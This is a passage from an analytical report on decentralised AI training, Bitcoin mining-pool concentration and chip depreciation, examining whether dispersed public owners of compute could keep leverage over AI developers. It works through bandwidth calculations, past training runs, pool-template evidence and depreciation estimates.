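A town that keeps control of its chips can run good open-weight models for as long as somebody publishes them, but it can't train a large model by itself. A few hundred towns, colleges and trusts might have enough chips between them, but the chips would be spread across hundreds of buildings joined by ordinary internet connections, and training normally needs them in one building. Researchers have found ways to train over such connections, and several small companies have used these methods to train models with up to 72 billion parameters.

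### Why training normally happens in one building

Conventional training puts copies of the model on many groups of chips. Each group processes a different part of a batch of text and computes a gradient, a list of how far to raise or lower each parameter. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same update before starting the next batch. Each gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, and a large run needs hundreds of thousands of updates.

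Companies build data centres around this exchange. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the links inside a server at hundreds of gigabytes a second and the links between servers at tens. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, which is less than a hundredth of one gigabyte. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long the conventional method would take at that speed for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters:

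updates needed = 14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 63 million tokens per batch ≈ 235,000

time per update = 2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

235,000 updates × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

The factor of two is there because each machine has to send its gradient and also receive the average.

Machine failures are a problem, as well as slow links. Every update waits for the slowest machine, so one failure stops all of them. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, as Avraham and colleagues recount. Meta could replace a broken machine and restart from a saved copy, but with hundreds of owners free to unplug whenever they like, ordinary training software would spend most of its time restarting.

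### Letting each site work alone for a while

DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, makes the sites communicate much less often. One cycle goes like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for many "inner steps" without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how its parameters have changed since the start of the cycle and sends the change, usually compressed.
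4. The system averages the changes and applies the result to the shared model, which is the "outer step".
5. Every site takes the updated model and begins again.

DiLoCo ran up to 500 inner steps per cycle with only a small loss of quality. Epoch AI calculates that this alone would cut the time required from 5,000 years to about ten.

Compression does most of the rest. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a version called SparseLoCo. It divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position:

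(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146 times less data

Each site keeps most of what it left out and adds it to the next cycle's change, so a small recurring adjustment eventually gets sent. Covenant AI, the company behind the model, used 30 inner steps, which together with the compression reduced traffic about 4,400-fold. With that reduction, the DeepSeek example would need a little over a year of communication. This estimate is optimistic because each site in SparseLoCo downloads every other site's changes, so the download grows with the number of sites.

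Working alone has a cost, since the copies drift apart between cycles and their average is a bit worse than a model trained in step. Going from one site to eight is equivalent to having 1.5 times less compute, according to Epoch AI. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, the penalty for *n* sites is:

1.5^(ln *n* ÷ ln 8)

This comes to about 1.8 for 20 sites, 3.8 for 1,000 and 6 for 10,000. The last figure is an extrapolation that Epoch AI calls naive. If these estimates are roughly right, a federation of 1,000 trusts that each trained in its own building would do as well as a single data centre with about a quarter of the chips. Grouping their machines into 20 regional sites would give much better results, but would make the trusts somewhat less independent.

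DiLoCo also requires each site to hold the whole model, which rules out households. Pluralis Research, the company that built Agora, instead splits the model so that each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to the next machine. For a passage of 4,096 tokens, those results would normally total 671 megabits at each handover, which would take over three seconds to send on a 200-megabit-per-second connection. Pluralis designs the model so that machines only need to send a hundredth of that amount. This approach suits larger models better, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the traffic but quadruples the calculation between handovers.

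### What people have trained so far

The table lists the main runs that trained a model from scratch. The compute figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B come from a standard approximation (6 × parameters × tokens). The MMLU scores are from Lidin and colleagues. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%.

| Model and developer | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Hardware pooled | MMLU |
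|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 sites with 112 H100s | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B, Nous Research | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 sites, each with at least 8 B200s | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B, Pluralis Research | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | About 60 outside machines at a time, plus Pluralis's own | Not given |

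The two older models perform poorly. Consilience does no better than guessing on MMLU, and Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model that came out around the same time and took a similar amount of compute. INTELLECT-1's weakness therefore probably had more to do with how little compute it used than with training over the internet.

Covenant-72B is much better. It slightly beats Meta's LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU (67.1% to 65.6%) with a bit over half the training compute, though it had the benefit of newer data and methods. After further training for conversation, it followed instructions well, but on school maths problems it scored 15 points below K2-Chat, a conventionally trained model of similar size. According to *ImportAI 449* (2026), people would have been pleased with it in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned now. LLaMA-2 came out in July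 2023, which puts Covenant-72B more than two and a half years behind the frontier, while the best open-weight models are only a few months behind.

Covenant's sites trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes. This kept their chips working 94.5% of the time, compared with about 82% for INTELLECT-1. Lidin and colleagues give the connection limits as 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. But one site's compressed changes come to nearly 16 gigabits, which would take more than two minutes to upload at that speed, longer than the whole 70-second exchange. The real connections were probably faster, so a household line may be too slow for a college to join such a run.

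Anyone with suitable hardware could join Covenant's run, so the system had to handle strangers who might send useless changes or copy others' work. A program called a validator tested submissions by applying them to the model and measuring whether its predictions improved. It marked down changes that helped more on random text than on the participant's assigned text. On average, 24 sites submitted changes in each cycle and the validator used 17. Ten towns, each with the 16-chip cluster that could serve 16,500 people, would together have roughly as many chips as this run at full strength.

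Pluralis ran a harder test, using mostly consumer graphics cards. Over 40 days in May and June 2026, 330 outside machines joined a total of 669 times and left 607 times. The system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster, and its training error stayed close to that of a comparison run in a data centre. Both runs used the same compression, so comparing them doesn't show how much the compression reduced quality. All the hardware combined, including Pluralis's own machines, had a peak speed of only about 40 H100s.

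INTELLECT-2, which Prime Intellect released in 2025, was made by improving an existing 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, so it isn't in the table. More than 800 machines took part. Most of the work in this kind of training is writing trial answers, and a machine can do that with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so it needs to communicate very little. The machines that wrote answers for INTELLECT-2 used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, but they can't tell whether decentralisation was the cause.

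Reinforcement learning still looks like the best use for a town's chips when they would otherwise sit idle, mostly at night. In Pluralis's system, a newly joined machine usually spends 500 steps catching up before its work counts. That took about seven hours at the speed of the 2026 run, so a machine available only overnight would contribute almost nothing. A machine writing trial answers for reinforcement learning only has to download the model before it starts.

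### Whether pooled hardware could catch up

In December 2025, Epoch AI put the largest decentralised runs at about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier runs, such as xAI's Grok 4. Decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for the frontier. If both trends held:

years to catch up = ln(1,000) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5.0

Epoch AI gives five and a half years, presumably because it used unrounded figures. Either way, the lines would cross between the end of 2030 and the middle of 2031.

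Epoch AI thinks the problem of slow connections can be solved, but expects decentralised training runs to be limited by how many chips anyone could gather. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, gives one estimate of that limit. It peaked in 2020 at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and 100 days at that rate would be enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4. Bitcoin gives a more generous estimate. Its network of paid participants had equipment worth around $30 billion, roughly the price of a one-gigawatt AI data centre, which could do a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

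From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs might grow another 50- to 5,000-fold, and that rapid growth could last three to six more years. That period looks too long, because at 20-fold a year a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. In those 2.8 years the frontier would grow almost 100-fold, so even in the Bitcoin case decentralised runs would still be about 20 times smaller than frontier runs when they reached their limit, and they would fall further behind afterwards.

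The runs since December 2025 also suggest slower growth. Covenant-72B falls within the range Epoch AI had already given for the largest runs, and Pluralis-8B used about half as much compute as INTELLECT-1. Staying on the trend would require finishing a run of roughly 10²⁵ operations around the end of 2026, about 20 times the compute used for Covenant-72B. Two runs are weak evidence, and Pluralis wasn't trying to set a size record, but there is no sign yet that the gap is closing.

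Pluralis's founder, Long, is far more hopeful. His *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024) argued that paid networks gather much more hardware than volunteers do, citing Bitcoin mining, which drew an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022. The 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to have by the end of 2024 would need only 240 megawatts, so he concluded that a decentralised network could outgrow any company. Payment probably does matter a lot, but his comparison is out of date, since Anthropic alone has now signed deals for up to 12 gigawatts with Amazon, with Google and Broadcom, and with AMD. Comparing electricity use also overstates the investment in Bitcoin mining relative to AI, because AI chips cost much more per watt than mining machines. A network would have to pay owners enough to turn down rent from a frontier developer, and in mid-2026 Anthropic was paying more than $5 per chip-hour.

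A federation of public owners might not need to reach the frontier. The open-weight Kimi K2.5 took about 12 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, which is much less than a thousandfold gap. If companies stopped publishing their models, towns and colleges that could manage a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's could at least keep replacing their old models.

### Large companies can use the same methods

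Kryś and colleagues distinguish two often-confused kinds of training. In multi-site training, which they call distributed training, one organisation directs several of its own data centres. Decentralised training pools hardware from independent contributors with no central coordinator. Both benefit from methods that reduce communication, and Kryś and colleagues expect the largest cloud companies to quickly adopt any improvement that helps them.

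Large companies can also avoid the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across 23 American sites, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity, joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre. Each link would carry 6 petabits a second, 100 million times the capacity of a 60-megabit home connection. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The sites could synchronise after every batch, avoiding DiLoCo's loss of quality.

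Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across neighbouring data-centre buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses, and to link sites when they can't get enough power for one.

Multi-site training weakens the bargaining position of some dispersed owners, because it relieves the shortages of land and power that give them leverage. It also makes an owner's refusal easier to work around, because a developer that loses one data centre can replace the compute by using several others, even distant ones.

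### Who sets the rules and who keeps the model

Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralised. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that Pluralis's 2026 run wasn't either. Pluralis ran the service that admitted machines, set the minimum hardware, decided which part of the model each machine would hold, and could expel a machine by declining to renew its credentials. It capped outside machines at about 60 at a time. Requests to join came from 612 internet addresses, 404 of which never got in. Pluralis's own machines did all the averaging and were the only ones to hold the first and last parts of the model. There were good engineering reasons for this, since an unreliable machine in charge of averaging can disrupt everyone else. Still, owning the outside machines gave contributors little say over the run.

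Contributors also couldn't easily have stopped the training run by withdrawing their machines. When many machines left at once about two-thirds of the way through, the model's error rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps. Engineers design these systems to survive departures, which also makes them resistant to strikes, especially when dozens of other potential contributors ask to join on a typical day.

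Covenant AI trained its model on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing computing power. In April 2026, less than a month after the model attracted wide notice, the company left. It complained that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves kept authority over a network promoted as decentralised, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Covenant AI accused him of suspending its rewards, restricting its moderation rights and selling tokens to put pressure on it. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reports that Steeves denied he could suspend the rewards. Whoever is right, a company that had just led the largest decentralised run so far believed that one person could punish it. Bitcoin's mining pools raised the same worry earlier.

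The dispute didn't put the model at risk, because Covenant AI had published it under a licence that lets anyone copy and use it. Contributors have a result that no network or company can take back, but publication gives them no control over how others use it and no income from it.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes Pluralis's design for letting participants train and run a model together without any of them ever holding all of it, so that customers would have to pay the network to use it. In theory, this is the closest decentralised training comes to giving owners a collective veto, because nobody could run the model if enough of them withdrew. But the model trails the frontier, so customers could switch to a better one. The owners would also depend heavily on whoever controlled admission to the network. In the 2026 run, no outside contributor held the full model, but Pluralis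 had machines holding every part and saved copies of each, so it could presumably have assembled the full model.

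## What happened to ownership and control in Bitcoin mining

Since 2009, anyone has been able to buy a machine and mine Bitcoin without permission, competing for the same rewards as a company that owns thousands of machines. Bitcoin mining is the largest test so far of computing hardware that anyone may own. Over time, most of the machines ended up with companies that had cheap electricity, and a few mining pools, firms that direct other people's machines, came to decide what nearly all the machines produce.

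### How mining works

Bitcoin's users share one public record of payments. About every ten minutes, a miner adds a batch of new payments, called a block, after beating other miners to solve a puzzle. The fastest known method is to guess at random, so a miner's chance of winning depends on its hashrate, the number of guesses its machines make per second. The winner collects newly created bitcoins (currently 3.125 per block) plus fees from the people making the payments.

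The software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty about every two weeks, so blocks keep arriving at the same rate however many machines take part. A new machine therefore doesn't increase the total reward, and the small share it earns comes out of everyone else's.

Anyone with more than half of the hashrate can outpace all other miners combined, and could then freeze a user's funds or wipe out past payments. A smaller share is still dangerous. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*, a pseudonymous developer's study of who produces the blocks, reports that a group with 40% has about a 50% chance of outpacing everyone else for six blocks (b10c, 2025).

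### From home computers to cheap power

People first mined on the processors of ordinary home computers. Harvey-Buschel and Kisagun (2016), in *Bitcoin Mining Decentralization via Cost Analysis*, describe the hardware that replaced them. Software for mining on graphics cards made ordinary processors unprofitable. Programmable chips came next, followed by chips that can only work on Bitcoin's puzzle. Each step made mining more expensive to take part in, because few people would own such a machine for any other reason. The number of miners peaked just before the programmable chips came out.

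Large owners also had an advantage in electricity. A home could run one to seven of the specialised machines on sale in 2015. A company that drew at least a megawatt could buy power on the wholesale market, where the average price in New York was 3.24 cents per kilowatt-hour. Miners at the time considered 4 cents the most they could accept.

The other advantages of size were small. Harvey-Buschel and Kisagun put the discount on an order of 300 or more machines at about 1.5%. Large sites spent over half of their initial investment on cooling, power distribution and other non-mining equipment and expenses, compared with 20% for a hobbyist. A hobbyist therefore got more hashrate per dollar of initial investment.

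In one set of calculations, halving the price of electricity raised profits by only 15% under 2015 conditions, but by 31% with a low bitcoin price and a larger network. So cheap power matters most in bad times, when owners without it lose money and have to switch off their machines. By 2016, professional miners controlled most of the hashrate.

### Why owners joined pools

An owner with only one machine also has to be extremely lucky. The network was making about 868 billion billion guesses a second in late July 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026). If a machine makes 200 trillion guesses a second, the number of blocks it can expect to win is:

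(200 trillion ÷ 868 billion billion) × 52,560 blocks a year ≈ 0.012 blocks a year

That is one block every 83 years. Miners therefore formed pools, which Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Pools for 2026* dates to 2011. Members work on the pool's next block and send the operator partial solutions, which show how much work each machine has done. The operator divides the rewards accordingly, so members get small, regular payments.

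But the operator also chooses which payments go into the block. It draws up a template and sends members only what their machines need to guess, which doesn't include the full list of payments. A member still owns the machine and can turn it off or point it at another pool, but the operator has the rest of the operational control.

Some pools have used this power. b10c recounts in *miningpool-observer* that in May 2021 the mining company Marathon moved all its machines to its own pool and announced that it had mined its first "clean" block, meaning one that left out payments that might break American sanctions. In January 2025 b10c's monitoring project found signs that another pool, F2Pool, was filtering such payments.

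 The filtering had little effect, because other pools put the payments into the blocks that followed. If pools that refuse a payment hold a share *s* of the hashrate, it waits on average:

blocks until somebody includes it = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

If pools with 10% of Bitcoin's mining power refuse to include a payment, its average wait rises from ten minutes to eleven. If pools with 58% refuse, the average wait is still only about 24 minutes, but with a majority they could also reject any block that contained the payment, and it might never go through. Dispersed control protects Bitcoin's users much as a large rental market protects OpenAI from a boycott by a fifth of the world's compute owners.

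### Separate names, shared templates

Most pools sign the blocks they produce, so anyone can count how many each pool has produced. By that count, b10c found that mining was least concentrated in May 2017, when the two largest pools had under 30% of the hashrate and the six largest had under 65%. By December 2023, the two largest had over 55% and the six largest had 90%.

Signatures can mislead, though, because a pool can pass on another pool's template under its own name. *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools* (b10c, 2024) recorded 690,000 sets of instructions that pools sent to their members between June and September 2024, and scored how closely the templates matched. Two pools that probably ran unmodified standard software scored about 1%, because pools learn of new payments at slightly different times and the order of payments affects the score. AntPool and Poolin scored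 99%, and AntPool and BTC.com scored 98%.

Looser or temporary links connected other pools to these three. In the previous month, AntPool had mined 24.8% of blocks under its own name, but the nine linked pools together had mined 37.6%, more than Foundry, the largest single pool. At the time, b10c considered it unproven that one entity controlled all nine.

A bug provided more evidence of links between pools. *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks* (b10c, 2025) examined four occasions between December 2024 and March 2025 when AntPool told its members to work on blocks that the network would have rejected, because they awarded the miner too many new bitcoins. Poolin and Binance Pool sent similarly faulty instructions each time, and Braiins and Ultimus did so three times. In the March case, members of all five pools spent about 35 seconds on worthless work. Another developer,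 boerst, had spotted that incident and thought it showed the pools were related. b10c agreed and concluded that one entity operated them.

This is strong evidence of shared infrastructure and weaker evidence about who owns the companies. Infrastructure matters more for control of the blocks. b10c counted AntPool and its associates as one pool and found that six pools made more than 95% of blocks in 2025.

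D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization* has the newest full set of shares, counted by signature over the month to mid-June 2026. Foundry had 27.2%, AntPool 19.0%, F2Pool 11.9%, SpiderPool 10.3%, ViaBTC 8.3% and MARA Pool 5.5%. The last row of the table regroups these figures using b10c's 2025 list of AntPool's associates, though some of these associates may have changed suppliers since then.

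| Period | Largest two | Largest six | Method of counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Under 30% | Under 65% | By signature |
| 2019–2022 | About 35% | About 75% | By signature |
| December 2023 | Over 55% | 90% | By signature |
| 2023 to early 2025 | 60–70% | 96–99% | AntPool's group as one |
| June 2026 | 46% | 82% | By signature |
| June 2026 | 58% | 94% | AntPool's group as one |

Concentration seems to have eased a little since its peak, whichever method is used, but the measured level depends heavily on the method. D-Central reports a score of 1,491 on a standard index of market concentration, just inside the range it labels "unconcentrated". Counting AntPool's group as one producer raises the score to about 2,030, well into the moderate range, and reduces the number of producers needed for a majority from three to two.

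### Who owns the machines

Pool shares reveal little about ownership, because a pool with a quarter of the hashrate might have ten members or ten thousand. In *A Deep Dive into Bitcoin Mining Pools*, Romiti, Judmayer and colleagues (2019) traced payments from three of the largest pools to their members over four weeks in early 2018. They grouped Bitcoin addresses that the same person or company probably controlled. At each pool, half of the payouts they identified went to a few recipients (20 at BTC.com, 15 at AntPool and 7 at ViaBTC), though each pool had thousands in all, with about 8,900 at BTC.com.

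These figures probably overstate the concentration of ownership. Some of the largest recipients were currency exchanges, which hold accounts for many separate miners. Two exchanges, Bixin and Huobi, received about a fifth of BTC.com's payouts. Romiti and colleagues could trace only 30% of AntPool's payments. A 2017 survey of mining companies by Hileman and Rauchs estimated that eleven large organisations controlled over half of the world's mining power.

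Ownership of the machines was therefore concentrated too, but apparently less than control of the blocks. In early 2018 three pools held a majority of the hashrate, and Bitmain, the leading maker of mining machines, owned two of them, including AntPool, which it still owns. A manufacturer that also runs a pool can influence miners when they buy a machine and when they choose a pool.

### Why small cost differences drive owners out

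In *Bitcoin*, Arnosti and Weinberg (2018) built a simple model of why ownership concentrates. Miners compete for a fixed prize. Each decides how much hashrate to buy at a constant cost per unit, and receives a share of the prize equal to its share of the total hashrate.

If everybody has the same costs, everybody buys the same amount, and a thousand miners end up with a thousandth each. Large owners actually have less reason to expand than small ones, because each new machine reduces the income of the machines they already own. A miner with a share *x* of a total hashrate *Q* gains (1 − *x*) ÷ *Q* of the prize from one more unit, and keeps buying until that gain has fallen to the cost of the unit, *c*. Rearranging gives:

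*x* = 1 − *c* × *Q*

The shares must add up to 100%, which determines *Q*. A miner whose cost is 1 ÷ *Q* or higher buys nothing, so 1 ÷ *Q* is the cut-off cost. Each active miner's share is 1 − (its cost ÷ the cut-off cost).

Suppose one miner's costs are 20% lower than another active miner's. The second miner's costs must be below the cut-off, so the first miner's must be more than 20% below it, which gives the first miner more than 20% of the network. This holds however many other miners there are.

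Differences in electricity prices alone could easily create a gap of that size. Arnosti and Weinberg note that a leading machine of the time cost about $2,000, and that powering it for a year in an average American home cost about another $2,000. A rival who paid the same for the machine but 40% less for power would spend $3,200 over the year instead of $4,000, or 20% less.

To work out whether a miner can stay in, add up the percentages by which each cheaper rival undercuts it. The miner stays only if the total is below 100. Arnosti and Weinberg give the example of a miner with three rivals whose costs are 20% lower and five whose costs are 10% lower:

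3 × 20 + 5 × 10 = 110

In this example, a miner with costs of 100 would drop out, because the cut-off would be about 98.6. Each of the three cheapest miners would have 18.8% of the network, and each of the other five would have 8.7%. If the excluded miner's costs were 95, it would return with about 3% of the network. A modest subsidy can therefore keep a small owner mining, although it has to continue for as long as rivals have lower costs.

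Economies of scale limit the number of miners even if all of them face the same prices. Arnosti and Weinberg represent these by making rewards proportional to investment raised to a power *α*, slightly above 1. In equilibrium a miner with a share *x* of the rewards spends *α* × *x* × (1 − *x*). To avoid a loss, it needs a share of at least 1 − 1 ÷ *α*, so the largest possible number of miners is:

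*α* ÷ (*α* − 1)

If *α* is 1.05, at most 21 miners can remain, and if it is 1.1, at most 11 can. Even if a second machine cost 98.6% as much as the first, at most 100 miners could remain. Economies of scale can also allow an established miner to deter a newcomer whose costs are lower.

The model explains the direction of change better than it predicts how many owners will remain. It assumes miners invest once, whereas real miners buy new machines and turn off old ones as the price moves. It also can't account for the thousands of small recipients whom Romiti and colleagues found in 2018, unless economies of scale were extremely weak. Some of those people probably had unusually cheap electricity or mined as a hobby, and pools had removed one disadvantage of being small by smoothing miners' income. b10c's figures can't show how many owners remain because they measure pools rather than the owners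 of machines.

Small owners still mine blocks sometimes. Independent miners found 41 blocks in 2026 up to 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *Independent Bitcoin Miners Find 41 Blocks So Far in 2026* (2026). The network produces about 144 blocks a day, so they found fewer than one in a thousand of the blocks mined in that period.

### Leaving a pool that grows too strong

Pool operators have less power than their shares of the hashrate suggest, because members can switch their machines to another pool within minutes by changing a setting. In June 2014, the pool GHash.io briefly reached about half of the network's hashrate. Many members left in alarm, and the operator promised to keep its share below 40%.

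Leading pools also lose their position fairly often. Romiti and colleagues found that the pools dominating mining in 2018 had not existed in early 2016, and that most of the largest pools of 2016 had shrunk. But the study's measure of inequality between pools peaked in June 2014, April 2016 and January 2018. The threat of miners leaving seems to have restrained particular operators but not prevented mining from becoming concentrated again in other pools.

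Binance Pool's recent closure shows how quickly members can leave a pool. In October 2026 it announced that it would close on 10 November. 中财网's *币安比特币矿池一周仅挖出一个区块 即将停止运营* (2026), a Chinese report on the closure, gives its hashrate as 26 billion billion guesses a second in December 2025 and 9.2 billion billion in October 2026. If the network was about as large as in July, the pool's October hashrate should have earned it about ten of the roughly 925 blocks that miners found in one week of early November, but it found one. Luck affects any single week, but most of the members it still had in October had probably left by then. Their departure may not disperse control, because 中财网 expects it could raise the shares of Foundry, AntPool and F2Pool.

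Pool members can escape a concentration of power only if they can see it. In mid-2024, a miner worried about AntPool's size could have switched to Poolin and still worked from almost exactly the same block templates. Each miner also has little reason to switch, because a safer network benefits every user, while the miner who switches may give up a better rate or steadier payments.

Stratum V2, a newer protocol for communication between pools and miners, might make it less necessary for miners to leave a pool. It includes an option for members to build their own templates, so they could share income through a pool without letting its operator choose the payments. Atlas21's *Stratum V2* (2026) reports that AntPool, Foundry, F2Pool and SpiderPool were among seven organisations that joined the protocol's working group on 7 May 2026. Those four pools made about 68% of blocks in the month to mid-June,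 so adoption by all of them would matter a great deal. But joining the working group commits them to very little, and a pool can adopt the protocol without letting members build their own templates.

Ocean, a pool that already lets members build their own block templates, had under 1% of the hashrate in April 2025 and 2.9% in June 2026, according to figures from b10c and D-Central. Its share has grown quickly, but most miners still let a pool operator build their templates.

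### What carries over to AI compute

The biggest difference between Bitcoin and AI is that Bitcoin miners compete for a fixed reward, so a new mining machine produces no extra bitcoins, while a new AI chip can do additional useful work. A town that runs an open-weight model for its residents gets the same answers from its chips no matter how many chips Anthropic buys.

The town's answers may cost about 3.6 times as much as a large company's, which means the company's costs are 72% lower. In Arnosti and Weinberg's contest, two rivals with that advantage would be enough to force the town out, because their combined advantage of 144% exceeds the 100% needed. The town doesn't have to win that contest, though, because it provides a public service.

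The model fits AI better where owners compete for the same customers. Developers racing to offer the best AI model are in something like a contest, and a small cost advantage could win one of them a large share. But the prize isn't fixed, because the developers' combined revenue is growing quickly.

AI chips also have more uses than Bitcoin machines, which can only mine. If no developer wants to rent a college's chips, the college can use them for teaching or research. A miner whose machine no longer earns enough to cover its electricity can only turn it off or sell it. But this flexibility also makes AI chips more tempting to lease out and more useful to a government that seizes them.

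The buildings and power connections used for Bitcoin mining can also be used for AI, and their owners have been moving to whichever use is more profitable. ChinaTechNews reports that Hut 8, Core Scientific and TeraWulf have signed AI data-centre agreements worth billions of dollars, including $26.6 billion for Hut 8 alone. Mining difficulty was 19.9% below its November 2025 peak by the end of July 2026, partly because mining had become less profitable and companies were moving their power to AI.

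Bitcoin's safety depends partly on an incentive that AI lacks. Romiti and colleagues cite an economic model in which miners don't attack the network as long as honest mining pays better than a single attack. A large miner who destroyed trust in Bitcoin would also destroy the value of its own machines. But a company or ruler that used AI to dominate other people might make its chips more valuable. The relatively peaceful history of concentrated mining is therefore weak evidence that concentrated compute would be safe.

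The experience with mining pools applies more directly to AI chips. Small owners of chips would still need someone to find customers, fill idle hours and maintain the machines, even though they don't face an 83-year wait for income. If a thousand trusts all hired the same manager, that manager could set a single policy for all of them. b10c could detect this kind of arrangement among mining pools because pools send their instructions to anyone who connects. Data-centre operators publish nothing comparable, so outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether the trusts were making their own decisions.

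Compute owners would also find it harder to withdraw their hardware than miners do. A miner can leave a pool in minutes, but SpaceX can't even give Anthropic notice until 2027. A town that wanted to be able to discipline its broker by leaving, as miners did with GHash.io, would need a contract that let it withdraw its chips at short notice, and tenants would probably pay less for chips on those terms.

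## Budgeting for hardware that must keep being replaced

An AI chip, unlike a Bitcoin machine, does the same amount of useful work no matter how many others exist. But its owner's bargaining power depends on holding a large share of the world's compute, and three things shrink that share: machines fail, newer chips make old ones uneconomic to power, and the world total grows. At the moment, growth in the world total shrinks it far more than the other two.

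### A fixed fleet in a growing world

Suppose a federation of public trusts owns 10% of the world's compute and then stops buying. If the world total grows 2.5-fold a year, close to its recent rate, and none of the federation's machines ever breaks:

share after *t* years = 10% ÷ 2.5^*t*

The last column of the table shows how long the rest of the world would need to make up for the loss if the federation switched everything off.

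| Years without buying | Share of world compute | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 42 days |
| 1 | 4% | 16 days |
| 2 | 1.6% | 6 days |
| 3 | 0.6% | 2.6 days |

After three years the federation still has every chip it started with, but a strike would last only a few days. Ten percent of all the compute sold by the end of 2025 is 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped that much in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

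Breakdowns work more slowly, although public figures on them are scarce. Meta's Llama 3 run, with its 419 interruptions in 54 days, gives a rough upper limit. Many of the interruptions had causes other than a dead chip, but if every one had destroyed one of the 16,384 chips, the yearly loss would be:

419 × (365 ÷ 54) ÷ 16,384 ≈ 17%

Even at that exaggerated breakdown rate, a 10% holding would still be 8.3% after a year if the world total did not grow. World growth would have to slow to about 1.2-fold a year before breakdowns reduced the share as much as growth did.

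*Lifespan of AI Chips* (Kshirsagar) gives a much shorter estimate, citing an unnamed Google architect who thinks heat and electrical stress kill a chip within one to two years at normal workloads, or three at most. This is hard to reconcile with Google's own practice. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) cites a note in which the research firm Alpine Macro reports that Google still runs seven- to eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation.

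Electricity costs are also a smaller threat than they look. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and a data centre uses roughly twice the power of its chips, so at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about 14 cents an hour. In early September 2026, an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). Staff, space and repairs add to the running costs, but the rental price is far above the cost of electricity.

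The pressure is greater at a site with no spare power. Nvidia's newer B200 draws about 1,000 watts and rented for $6.75 an hour that week, compared with about $4.70 for each kilowatt of H100s. A cloud company that is short of power therefore has a reason to scrap working H100s, but a college with spare electricity can keep them.

### How long a chip stays useful

The best measure of how long a chip stays useful for training the largest models is Epoch AI's "frontier lifespan". This is the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest at the time. The median for modern chips is 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5, but it is based on only five chip designs. Because the lifespan is counted from release, a trust that receives its chips a year later gets a year less of use at the frontier.

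Large technology companies assume longer lives in their accounts. Tully (2026) reports in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race* that they spread the cost of AI hardware over five or six years, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has defended that range. Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, estimates that such assumptions will understate the industry's costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

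Tully also reports that Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates puts the economic life at about three years. By Brightman's figures, which include the purchase cost and the cost of capital, an H100 makes a profit of $36,000 in its second year and loses more than $4,400 in its fourth. Even at a loss on this measure, an owner who has already paid for the chip should keep running it as long as it brings in more than it costs to operate. The fourth-year loss also seems to assume low rents, because a fully rented H100 would take in almost $29,000 a year at $3.28 an hour.

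The disagreement matters to a public owner because the expected lifespan determines how much it saves each year. Suppose the 16-chip cluster that could serve a town of 16,500 people costs $1 million. If the town expects the cluster to last six years, it sets aside about $167,000 a year, or $10 per resident. If the cluster needs replacing after three years, the town will have saved only half the money it needs.

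### Rents for old chips fell, then rose

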